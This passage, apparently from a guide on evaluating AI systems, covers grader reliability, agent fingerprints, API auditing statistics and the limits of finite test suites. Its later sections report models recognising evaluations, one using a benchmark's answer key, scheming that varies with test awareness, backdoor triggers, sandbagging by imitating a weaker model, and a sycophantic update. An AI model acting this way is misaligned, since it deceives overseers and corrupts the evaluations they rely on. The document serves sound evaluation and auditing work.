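Larger models also err in different directions. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited transcripts of agents responding to harmful requests to produce 16 that should fail the rubric and 16 that should pass. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the failing transcripts and 15 of the passing ones correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 14 and 12 correctly. Both were right on 26 of 32 (81%), but Claude tended to miss violations and Gemini tended to flag ones that weren't there. With 16 transcripts of each kind, the contrast could be partly chance, but a safety evaluator would want the rates of missed violations and false alarms rather than the overall accuracy.

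A grader can also give the same verdict to responses that should be graded differently. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one small model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a rubric and one meant to violate it, and another small model judged them. The judge's verdict stayed the same in 39.6% of the 493 pairs and changed in the right direction in only 37.7%.

### Kill ratios and human assessment

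Altered inputs are much cheaper than expert labels, but they may not rank graders in the same order as experts would. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using judges that look for mistakes in domain class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a software system, their properties and how they relate. The judge receives a diagram and a written description of the system, and lists the problems it finds.

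The researchers defined 11 operators, such as removing a class, reversing a relationship or adding a concept from an unrelated field. They applied these to 50 diagrams, which produced 547 mutants. Six judge configurations (three models, each with a short and a more detailed prompt) examined every mutant. A judge counted as killing a mutant if at least one of the problems it listed closely matched the planted defect, according to a program that compares sentence meanings.

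For the human assessment, the six configurations examined ten unaltered diagrams and produced 428 complaints. Annotators trained in this kind of modelling decided which were valid.

| Model, both prompts together | Mutants killed | Complaints judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| gemma4:e4b | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| gpt-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| gpt-5.3-codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |

The kill ratio and the human assessment put 11 of the 15 pairs of configurations in the same order, and their correlation was 0.624. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only six configurations, unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least this strong nearly one time in five.

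The bottom two rows show that the kill ratio doesn't account for false complaints. The two GPT models found almost the same share of planted defects, but about two-thirds of gpt-5-mini's complaints about unaltered diagrams were wrong. A judge that lists many problems is more likely to name the planted one by luck. The kill ratio therefore needs to be reported with a second figure from unaltered inputs, as in Mohammadi's paired measure.

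The breakdown by operator is more useful for repairing a grader than the overall kill ratio of 82.4%. The judges caught 97.8% of properties added from an unrelated field but only 62.3% of missing properties, so one possible repair is to tell the judge to check the diagram for each property in the description.

The human assessment was itself not very reliable. Two annotators labelled each complaint as valid, invalid or uncertain, and they chose the same label 65% of the time. Delcourt and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced matching labels for just under half of the complaints. Another annotator then settled the disagreements and uncertain cases, so one person decided the final label for more than a third of the complaints.

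This is a reason to be careful with finer labels. Suppose the researchers had divided "invalid" into "misreads the diagram" and "misreads the description". For any given set of judgments, splitting a label like this can lower the share of matches but never raise it, because two people who choose the same narrow label have also chosen the same broad one. Settling disagreements afterwards gives each item one agreed label but doesn't make the distinction clearer. If people can't apply a label consistently, an evaluator can't reliably check whether a grader does.

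Graders should disagree less about labels that refer to something visible in the record than about labels that require an opinion. They can check the label "the log contains no identity check before the refund" against the log, but they may disagree about whether "the agent was careless about identity". Planted defects have a similar advantage because the evaluator knows what changed, though a known change isn't always a serious defect. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants and found that in ten of them the change had done little harm to the diagram.

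### Comparing runs without labels

Another approach is to check whether two batches of runs differ in any way, without using the labels. AgentAssay, the testing framework that combines five kinds of coverage, also reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers. These describe how the agent divided its calls among its tools, how many steps it took, how long and complex its output was, what types of action it chose, whether it met errors and recovered, and what the run cost.

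The evaluator collects fingerprints from the old version of an agent and from the new one, and applies Hotelling's T² test, which compares the averages of many measurements at once:

T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · dᵀS⁻¹d.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the difference between the two average fingerprints, and S describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. Dividing by S gives more weight to shifts in features that are usually steady. AgentAssay first replaces the features with a smaller set of combinations that account for at least 95% of the variation.

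Suppose the test uses a single feature, the number of tool calls. The old refund agent makes 4 calls on average and the new one makes 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both and 20 runs of each. Then T² = (400/40) × (0.5/0.5)² = 10, which is above the 5% threshold of about 4.1. The test would detect a change even if both versions passed every run, and the cause might be that the new version often skips the identity check.

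In AgentAssay's main experiment, fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes and pass-or-fail testing detected 0%. The experiment covered ten combinations of model and task, with 25 repetitions of each. (The same paper also gives the fingerprint figure as 79%.)

The comparison is much less favourable to fingerprints than it sounds. Every model passed every run, so the pass rate never dropped and the pass-or-fail test was certain to score 0%. The fingerprints detected shifts in features such as output length and the structure of the steps. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation, so nobody had yet measured how many planted faults the fingerprints would catch. The 86% is therefore the rate at which they detected differences, some of which may not matter to any user.

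A fairer trial would plant faults that don't change the pass rate, as in mutation testing, and use exact copies and harmlessly reworded agents as controls. The results for the refund agent would probably be mixed. Its fingerprint would change if it stopped calling the identity tool, but might not if it became dishonest and gave a false reason about as long as the true one. Fingerprints are best used to choose which transcripts to read, leaving a person or grader to decide what the differences mean.

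### When to stop splitting

Using more classes also requires more data. Suppose one run in ten ends in a wrongful refund, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of noticing if that rate doubles. At the usual 5% significance level, this takes about 200 runs of each version. If the evaluator divides wrongful refunds into four equally common kinds and only one doubles, from 2.5% to 5%, detecting the change takes about 900 runs of each version. Adding graders has a similar effect. Six yes-or-no graders allow 64 combinations of verdicts, so 100 runs would provide fewer than two per combination on average.

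False alarms accumulate across graders as they do across cells. Six independent graders that each wrongly flag 5% of good runs will together flag 26% of them. This becomes a problem when faults are rare. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the runs flagged by the reply-only judge would contain a fault.

Scales with many levels are also less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. Dev and colleagues found that their judges were reliable on two safety benchmarks with binary labels but less reliable on student essays marked from 1 to 6. When the researchers paraphrased ten essays without changing their meaning, one judge gave the expected score to only four. Most errors on the essay benchmark were small, and the four judges' average errors ranged from 0.23 to 0.48 points. A developer comparing average scores might tolerate errors of that size, but they could easily move an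 essay across a pass mark.

A workable rule is to keep splitting a label until the behaviours it covers would all lead the report's reader to take the same action. For example, "wrongful refund" needs splitting for developers who will repair the agent, but not for a manager who will withdraw it whichever behaviour caused the refund.

Before adopting a split that passes this test, the evaluator can check that it works in practice by having two people independently apply the new labels to the same transcripts, and by running the grader on pairs of transcripts altered to differ only in the new distinction. If the people disagree, or the grader does no better than it does on unaltered runs, the definition needs to refer to something more visible in the record. If there are too few runs to estimate a separate rate for each new label, the evaluator can report the broad label and list the individual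 cases underneath.

Even if a report uses only two labels, it makes sense to keep the full transcript and final state of every run, where privacy and storage allow. An evaluator can regrade a run later, but only using the details that were saved.

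## Comparing deployed models through an API

An outside auditor who reaches a model only through an API usually has no tool logs or database to save. The model may also change between audits without announcement.

Even a company with full access to its own model can miss a change in behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The company's evaluations generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

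An auditor who suspects this kind of conflation can compare the systems' replies instead of their scores:

1. Take two systems, or two versions of one system, that the suite scores alike.
2. Send both the same broad set of prompts and keep every reply.
3. Test whether the replies differ by more than chance would explain.
4. Find out what the difference is, and decide whether the evaluation should report it.

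The prompts need to go well beyond the suite's own. For example, the four refund cases cannot expose the agent that pays until day 40. If the auditor sends requests from verified customers with orders anywhere from 1 to 90 days old, about one in nine of those requests will expose it.

### Testing whether two sets of replies differ

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for judging whether two samples come from the same distribution. They measure the distance between two systems with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt, let y and y′ be two replies from one system, let z and z′ be two replies from the other, and let k be a measure of how similar two replies are, called a kernel. Then

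MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E is the average over many replies. The distance is zero if replies from different systems are, on average, as similar as replies from the same system.

In t3, an unverified customer has a recent order. The old agent always declines, and the new one pays 10% of the time. If k is 1 when two decisions match and 0 when they do not, its average is 1 for two decisions by the old agent, 0.82 for two by the new agent, and 0.9 for one from each. The MMD is therefore 1 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.02.

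An observed distance may be due to chance. To check, the auditor pools both systems' replies to each prompt, randomly reassigns them to the two systems many times, and recalculates the distance each time. The p-value is the share of reassignments that produce a distance at least as large as the original.

The kernel determines which differences count. If k compares only passes and failures, the test can't distinguish behaviours that the grader scores the same. Gao and colleagues preferred a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same character or token, which is sensitive to many kinds of change, including harmless rewording. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel suited to agents, which counts two actions as the same only if they come from the same prompt template and use the same tool. That kernel would detect that a refund agent had begun to skip the identity check, but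 not that it had begun to lie about its reasons.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test that counts matching tokens had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was less sensitive to these alterations when it compared characters instead of tokens. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (specific models offered by specific providers) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

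They also compared these distances with accuracy on a coding benchmark. The two were only moderately related, and some pairs of endpoints had similar accuracy but very different replies. In one pair with almost the same accuracy, both endpoints solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but one wrote incorrect code and the other produced nonsense.

### The behavioural shift test

An auditor who cares about one behaviour can test for a change in that behaviour alone. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, presented such a test at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It compares a baseline model, such as the version a regulator approved, with the current one:

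1. Choose an automated scorer that rates each reply from 0 to 1 for the behaviour, a limit α on the risk of a false alarm, and a tolerance ε for changes too small to matter.
2. Send the next prompt to both models and score the replies, giving b for the baseline and b′ for the current model.
3. Calculate the betting score S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε. Here φ is a neural network trained on the earlier scores to tell the two models apart. Its output stays between −q and q, where q is less than 1/2, so S is always positive.
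4. Multiply the running total W, called the wealth, by S. The wealth starts at 1.
5. If W reaches 1/α, stop and report a change. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and go on to the next prompt.

The network in effect bets on how the two models' scores will differ. If the models differ by more than the tolerance, a good network wins more than it loses, so the wealth grows.

The error guarantee follows from how the test defines distance. The distance between the two models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If this is at most ε, the average value of S is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, however long the test runs.

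With α = 5%, the test reports a change once the wealth reaches 20. Suppose the network's bets would multiply the wealth by 1.02 per prompt if the tolerance ε were zero. Reaching 20 would then take 152 prompts. A tolerance of 0.0038 raises this to 188, and with a tolerance of 0.02 the wealth slowly shrinks, so the test doesn't report a change.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on toxicity, using an automated scorer and three small open models. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With ε = 0, the test distinguished even the closest Llama 3 versions from the original in almost 80% of trials, using at most 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

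They chose a tolerance of 0.0038 by measuring how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words. At about that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of the model they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as converting code to text. At much higher tolerances, it stopped detecting them. In a second experiment, on translation, they set the tolerance to the change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

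The guarantee limits false alarms, but it does not ensure that the test will detect every important change. The toxicity scorer would probably give the same score to a true and a false reason for declining a refund. The test can also miss changes because it pools scores from all the prompts. Suppose the scorer gives 1 if a refund agent pays and 0 if it does not, and the four refund cases are equally common. The agent that ignores identity and the agent that ignores the date both pay in half the cases, so their scores have the same distribution, and the test cannot distinguish them however many prompts it uses. Testing verified and unverified customers separately would reveal the difference. Gao and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it compares only replies to the same prompt.

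### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Auditors often check results as they arrive and stop once they find something. But an ordinary test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the auditor fixes the number of runs in advance and tests once. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated such a test after every new observation, which Li describes as the usual industry practice. The repeated testing raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

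Tests based on betting avoid this, and they can also let the auditor use earlier results to choose what to test next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis that a system meets a target success rate in every reasonably common group of requests. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a request from it at random and updates the evidence.

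For example, suppose the target is 90% and the auditor bets that the true rate is 70%. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the first three requests fail, the evidence reaches 27, which passes the threshold of 20 for rejecting the hypothesis at the 5% level. Five failures and nine successes are also enough. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. Drawing requests at random within each group matters because an auditor who picks requests already known to fail can make almost any system look faulty.

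A targeted audit can show that a system is not robust by finding a group with a low success rate, but passing the audit does not by itself show that the system is robust. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing would support that conclusion, in the limit of a very large budget, if the auditor's strategy were certain to find a weak group whenever one existed. Few auditors could show this for a strategy that relies on their own ideas about where to look.

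### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent run, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of missing it in 1,000 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 3/p runs in general.

Seeing a behaviour once in one system does not show that the other system lacks it. The table gives the number of runs needed for several aims, using the usual 5% significance level for the comparisons.

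| Aim, for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs | Chance of success | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| See it at least once | 50% | 693 |
| See it at least once | 95% | 2,995 |
| See it at least once | 99% | 4,603 |
| Show that one system does it more than another that never does | 80% | about 7,900 of each |
| Show that the rate has doubled to two in 1,000 | 80% | about 23,500 of each |

The fourth row is so much larger than the second because one or two occurrences in one set of runs and none in the other could easily be chance. With equal numbers of runs, the auditor needs at least six occurrences against none for Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 5%.

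By the same arithmetic, two systems can differ even when a test finds no difference. If neither shows the behaviour in 3,000 runs, each could still have a rate of up to about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. With only 1,000 runs each, that limit rises to about three in 1,000. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a system handling a million requests a day would show the behaviour about 1,000 times daily, while the other might never show it.

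General tests of whether two sets of replies differ are even less suited to rare behaviours. In the refund example, paying an unverified customer 10% of the time produced an MMD of 0.02. If the model does so only 0.1% of the time, the MMD is 0.000002, or 10,000 times smaller. Counting a rare behaviour directly works better if the auditor already knows which one to look for. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed for isolated behaviours such as backdoors, which appear only when a particular trigger is present.

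The chance of finding a behaviour also depends on whether the 3,000 runs use different prompts. A behaviour may occur once in 1,000 runs because it happens occasionally on any prompt, or because it always happens on a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of requests. In the second case, 3,000 different prompts still give a 95% chance of finding it. But if the auditor runs 100 prompts 30 times each, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 is of that kind, and repeating them cannot help. Using many different prompts is therefore safer when searching for a behaviour, while repeated runs are useful for measuring how often it happens on a prompt that has already produced it.

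### Changes behind the API

A real difference in replies may come from something other than the model. The provider may add a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each request), alter the sampling settings, or send some requests to another model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) studies partial routing, in which a provider sends a fraction r of requests to a substitute model. The auditor then receives replies from the mixture (1 − r)P + rR, where P and R are the reply distributions of the advertised model and the substitute. The paper's method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, because models differ in how their answers deviate from randomness, and counts the replies that would be unusual for the advertised model.

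Suppose 1% of the advertised model's replies are unusual in this sense, compared with 50% of the substitute's, and the provider diverts one request in ten to the substitute. About 5.9% of all replies will then be unusual. If the auditor sends 100 requests and raises an alarm at four or more unusual replies, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% and the chance of catching the diversion is about 85%. In tests on commercial models, IRIS caught a 30% diversion 85% of the time on average, counting only pairs of models different enough for the method to work.

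*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also differ in their sampling settings and default system prompts, so an audit has to compare an endpoint with a range of legitimate configurations. Gao and colleagues did a simple version of this. They accepted two references, Meta's weights at full and at reduced precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This protects honest providers but makes the test less sensitive. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which are meant to give stable results despite changes in prompts and settings. That helps identify a model, but an auditor of behaviour may want to detect a new system prompt, since it can change what users experience.

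The auditor also has to test the product that people use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made its coding product worse for some users. One was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions left idle for more than an hour. The API was unaffected, so an auditor comparing replies through it would have found no difference.

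Some tests are sensitive enough to detect almost any change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for very short prompts on which two words tie as the model's most likely first word. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so a few one-word replies are enough to detect the change. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one, in its public changelog. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which uses the probabilities that some APIs report with each word, found 37 suspected changes in more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints.

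Many of the differences that such tests detect may not matter. When Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare providers of the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the flagged differences to real differences in quantization and low-level software. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, traced one detected change to a provider that had switched hardware after a machine failed. They add that some endpoints vary constantly because of factors such as server load. As with fingerprints of an agent's runs, a detected difference is a reason to read the transcripts but is not yet a finding.

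To measure this kind of noise, the auditor can sample the same endpoint at two different times and see how much its outputs vary. To reduce it, the auditor can alternate requests between the two systems so that both face similar conditions. Running the whole comparison on a system with a planted change shows whether the test is sensitive enough to detect a change that matters.

If a language model grades the replies, the grader may change too. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of items with human labels and has the current grader mark them again at regular intervals. The system under test has no influence on these items, so a shift in their marks suggests that the grader has changed. Li's method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs after an upgrade of the grading model, and in 110 of 120 runs after the grading instructions were made stricter. The other ten runs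 show that a changed grader can trigger an alarm about the system before the grader's own change is detected, so the fixed items need frequent checks.

### Finding out what the difference is

An auditor cannot learn what changed from a small p-value alone. Reading a few dozen pairs of replies may be enough to find out, but language models can now do much of this comparison on thousands of pairs.

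*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) divides the prompts into groups by topic. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a difference between the two systems. A second model receives the proposed difference and a reply to a new prompt, without being told which system wrote it, and scores how well the reply fits each system. The proposal passes if these scores separate the systems better than chance. Because the method tests many proposals, it applies a correction that aims to keep false proposals to 5% of those that pass.

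The method was tested on a model given hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a particular political or personal outlook. The method recovered the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the prompt groups led to a correct description. Each proposal costs about nine cents.

It also found a difference that a standard test had missed. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model and then measured its personality with a benchmark that looks only at whether the model would answer yes or no. The results hardly changed, but in longer replies the edited model often brought up unrelated political material about Albania, Belarus and the USSR, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. The Albanian material probably came from the edits, one of which concerned Albania's capital.

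The choice of prompts can determine whether an audit finds a difference between models. A Llama 2 model was also compared with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 proposed differences passed. On prompts that ask the model to complete sentences about people and other subjects, an average of ten out of 50 passed, because the altered model more often left answers blank or got facts wrong. The differences that passed were mild. Given one reply from each model, a typical one could be used to tell which model wrote which reply about 59% of the time.

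Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 real user requests. Their methods produced the hypothesis that the newer preview used more tables and mathematical notation, a change nobody had documented. A simple count confirmed this. Tables appeared in 13.9% of replies, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

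The same methods failed on a model that some of the same researchers had earlier trained to assume its user was a woman. They correctly showed that the model's replies were shorter and less detailed, but this was a side effect of the training. The replies never stated the assumption, partly because few of the requests gave the model an opportunity to state it. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet ready to serve as safety audits on their own.

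A description can also pass validation without being entirely accurate. Pope and colleagues note that their descriptions often combine several differences, and that passing shows only that the description as a whole helps to tell the systems apart. If a description says a new refund agent is "friendlier and more generous", the friendliness alone may have been enough for it to pass, so the auditor would have to test the generosity separately.

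### Turning a difference into a test

Once the auditor knows what the difference is, they should decide whether to report it based on the purpose of the evaluation. A rise in the number of tables may matter a great deal to a developer whose software parses the replies, but not to an auditor checking for dishonesty. The auditor should not base this decision on the p-value, which mostly reflects the size of the effect and the number of replies.

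If the difference matters, the auditor can rewrite it as a question that a grader can answer from a single reply, such as "Does the reply promise a refund on an order more than 30 days old?" The auditor then estimates how often the answer is yes for each system on new prompts. The prompts that first revealed the difference tend to exaggerate it, because the auditor noticed it partly through luck.

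A suite that misses a difference in behaviour needs new inputs if its tests never trigger the difference, or a new label if its scoring hides it. It needs new inputs to catch the agent that pays until day 40. A broad sample of requests might show wrongful payments on days 33, 36 and 39. The auditor would then try every day from 31 to 45, find that the payments stop after day 40, and add a test at the boundary, on day 31.

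OpenAI took this approach after withdrawing its update and began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. Anthropic had a similar experience with one of its three changes, an instruction limiting the length of the coding product's replies. Its original evaluations showed no decline over several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company now plans to run a broad suite for every change to that prompt.

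A new test should give different results for the two systems it was written to distinguish, over enough runs to rule out chance. The auditor should draw new prompts for the next comparison, because a developer may by then have adjusted the system to pass the old ones.

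## What no finite suite can separate, and how to word the finding

However many tests like this an auditor adds, some different behaviours will still get the same result. Suppose the longest conversation in the refund suite has six messages. An agent that follows the rule for six messages but pays anyone who is still asking at the seventh passes every test. A seven-message test catches this agent but misses one that first breaks the rule at the eighth message. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, give the general argument that if the longest test has N inputs, a system can behave correctly for N inputs and differently after that.

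A finite suite can therefore establish how a system behaves on every input only if the evaluator assumes something about the system. Software testers call the set of systems they consider possible a *fault domain*. It serves the same purpose as an evaluator's list of candidate behaviours, but it can include a huge number of systems that nobody has written down.

### Complete tests for a machine with few states

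Complete testing is possible for finite-state machines, and the assumption it needs is simple. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and each input produces an output and moves the machine to a next state, possibly the same one. Edward Moore asked in 1956 what an experimenter could learn about such a machine from the outside. Chow (1978) and Vasilevskii independently found a method for testing one completely, now called the W-method. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if a machine passes these tests and has no more states than its specification, it gives the right output on all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

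Take a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it. A push does nothing if it is locked, and otherwise lets one person through and locks it again. Three tests are enough:

- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

The last push in each test shows which state the earlier inputs led to. Together, the tests check where a coin and a push lead from each of the two states. If the real turnstile has only two states and passes every test, it will respond correctly to any sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

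Suppose the turnstile jams after its first customer, so it still accepts coins but never opens again. It passes all three tests because none of them includes a second customer. Being jammed is a third state, so this turnstile lies outside the fault domain.

The tester can allow for extra states by running more tests. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the W-method's suite as

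T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W,

where each test joins one sequence from each part. P contains sequences that reach every state in the specification, I^(≤k+1) contains every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, W contains sequences that tell the states apart, and k is the number of extra states the tester allows for. For the turnstile, k = 0 gives the three tests above, once the tester drops any test that is just the beginning of a longer one. With k = 1 there are six tests, and one of them (coin, push, coin, push) catches the jam.

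Each extra state doubles the number of tests, so allowing for 20 extra states takes more than three million tests. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to n²·|I|^(k+1), where n is the number of states in the specification, |I| is the number of possible inputs and k is the number of extra states, according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022).

Real software can easily have far more than 20 extra states. Vaandrager and Melse point out that one additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Ten such variables could turn the turnstile's two states into 2,048, and the number of tests would have more than 600 digits.

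Other assumptions can reduce the number of tests needed for complete testing. In an example from Kruger and colleagues, a coffee machine with four inputs needs 112 tests if it may have two extra states. It needs only 12 if the tester also assumes that two of the inputs never lead to a new state, but a tester who sees only outputs can't check this. Vaandrager and Melse assume instead that every extra state lies within a few inputs of a normal one. They prove that two established methods are complete under this assumption, which allows for many more extra states.

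### Why this does not carry over to a language model

A language model with fixed weights and a limited input length can treat only a finite number of situations differently, but the known bound on that number is too large to use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. Nobody has found a smaller bound. The classical methods also assume that a machine in a given state always responds to an input in the same way, but most deployed models' responses vary from run to run.

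Moore knew that a combination lock defeats practical testing because it stays shut until someone enters the right sequence. A model with a backdoor behaves in much the same way. If the trigger is a phrase of five words from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ phrases to try.

Evaluators of language models therefore have to rely on narrower assumptions. For example, testing all 32 combinations of five conditions separates 4.3 billion decision rules, but only if nothing else affects the agent's decision. The test itself might affect it.

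### When a system can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness means that a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is in a test. It need not involve a plan or intention. Suppose every order number in the refund suite starts with 000, and the agent has come to check identity only when it sees that prefix. The agent will pass every test that uses these order numbers, however many are added.

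Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this problem. It concerns alignment hypotheses, which are accounts of what drives a model and so of how it would act in any situation. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The model can act on information that is related to whether it is in an evaluation.
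3. Two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every evaluated interaction but different behaviour elsewhere.

No test within that evaluation can then tell the two hypotheses apart, because they give every possible record the same probability. The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional.

A simulation shows how large the hidden difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. In evaluation, visible guardrails always surround the bridge, while in deployment they are present only half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. The other takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting:

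| Agent | Failure rate in evaluation | Failure rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Another 100,000 evaluation runs would not have separated the two agents, but ten deployment runs would have had a 99.9% chance of showing the second agent fail. Santos-Grueiro designed both agents, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

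Santos-Grueiro also trained a small open language model to choose between two harmless labels, depending on whether its instructions described an evaluation. On new prompts, the model always gave the intended label when the instructions kept their original wording, but did so in only 15.9% of cases when they were reworded. A language model can therefore be trained to switch its behaviour in response to an evaluation cue, but rewording the cue may be enough to expose a crude switch.

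Some people object that training favours simple rules, and "behave well only in tests" is more complicated than "behave well". Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary training on about 1,500 examples produced this behaviour. This shows that the behaviour is easy to learn, but the training examples demonstrated it directly, so the result does not show that a model would acquire it without being taught.

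### Evidence that models recognise tests

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several reports from AI companies. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and had then found and used the answer key. In other research, Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of cases in a destructive coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to take part.

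Models voice this recognition only some of the time. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts. The 9% and 26% figures come from different evaluations, so the gap between them does not measure how much recognition goes unspoken.

A model's ability to recognise a test undermines a safety claim only if recognition changes the behaviour the claim is about. The most direct evidence that it does comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour in the tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness. As Vishwarupe and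 colleagues note, the experiments did not repeat the tests under conditions resembling ordinary use, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### What passing can show about ability

Evaluators often want to show that a model *cannot* do something, such as help to make a weapon. Mahran proves that behavioural tests are poorly suited to this. If a model cannot tell apart two inputs that require different answers, it must answer both in the same way, so it will get at least one wrong in any test that includes both. But a model that can tell them apart can still answer as if it couldn't. Passing a test therefore shows that the model can tell apart the inputs the test requires it to, but its behaviour cannot show that it is unable to tell others apart.

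The proof concerns only whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. For example, a system that repeats every input word for word distinguishes all of them but can't solve any of them.

In Mahran's earlier example of worked solutions, a model that follows the reasoning and one that ignores it can give identical replies if the grader reads only the final answer. Adding a second grader that reads the reasoning lets a cooperative model prove that it follows the reasoning. But the second grader still can't distinguish a model that lacks this ability from one that hides it by replying as if every argument were valid.

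In the extreme case, a model imitates a weaker one perfectly. This is possible in principle if it can tell apart everything that the weaker model can. An evaluator who sees only behaviour could not then distinguish the two, even with harder questions or better prompts, because the imitation would match the weaker model on every input.

This also affects attempts to detect hidden ability. A detector that treats failure as a sign of hidden ability will flag models that are actually weaker than the evaluator, and miss a stronger model that limits its performance to match the evaluator's. Mahran therefore argues that any test of such a detector should include actually weak models as controls.

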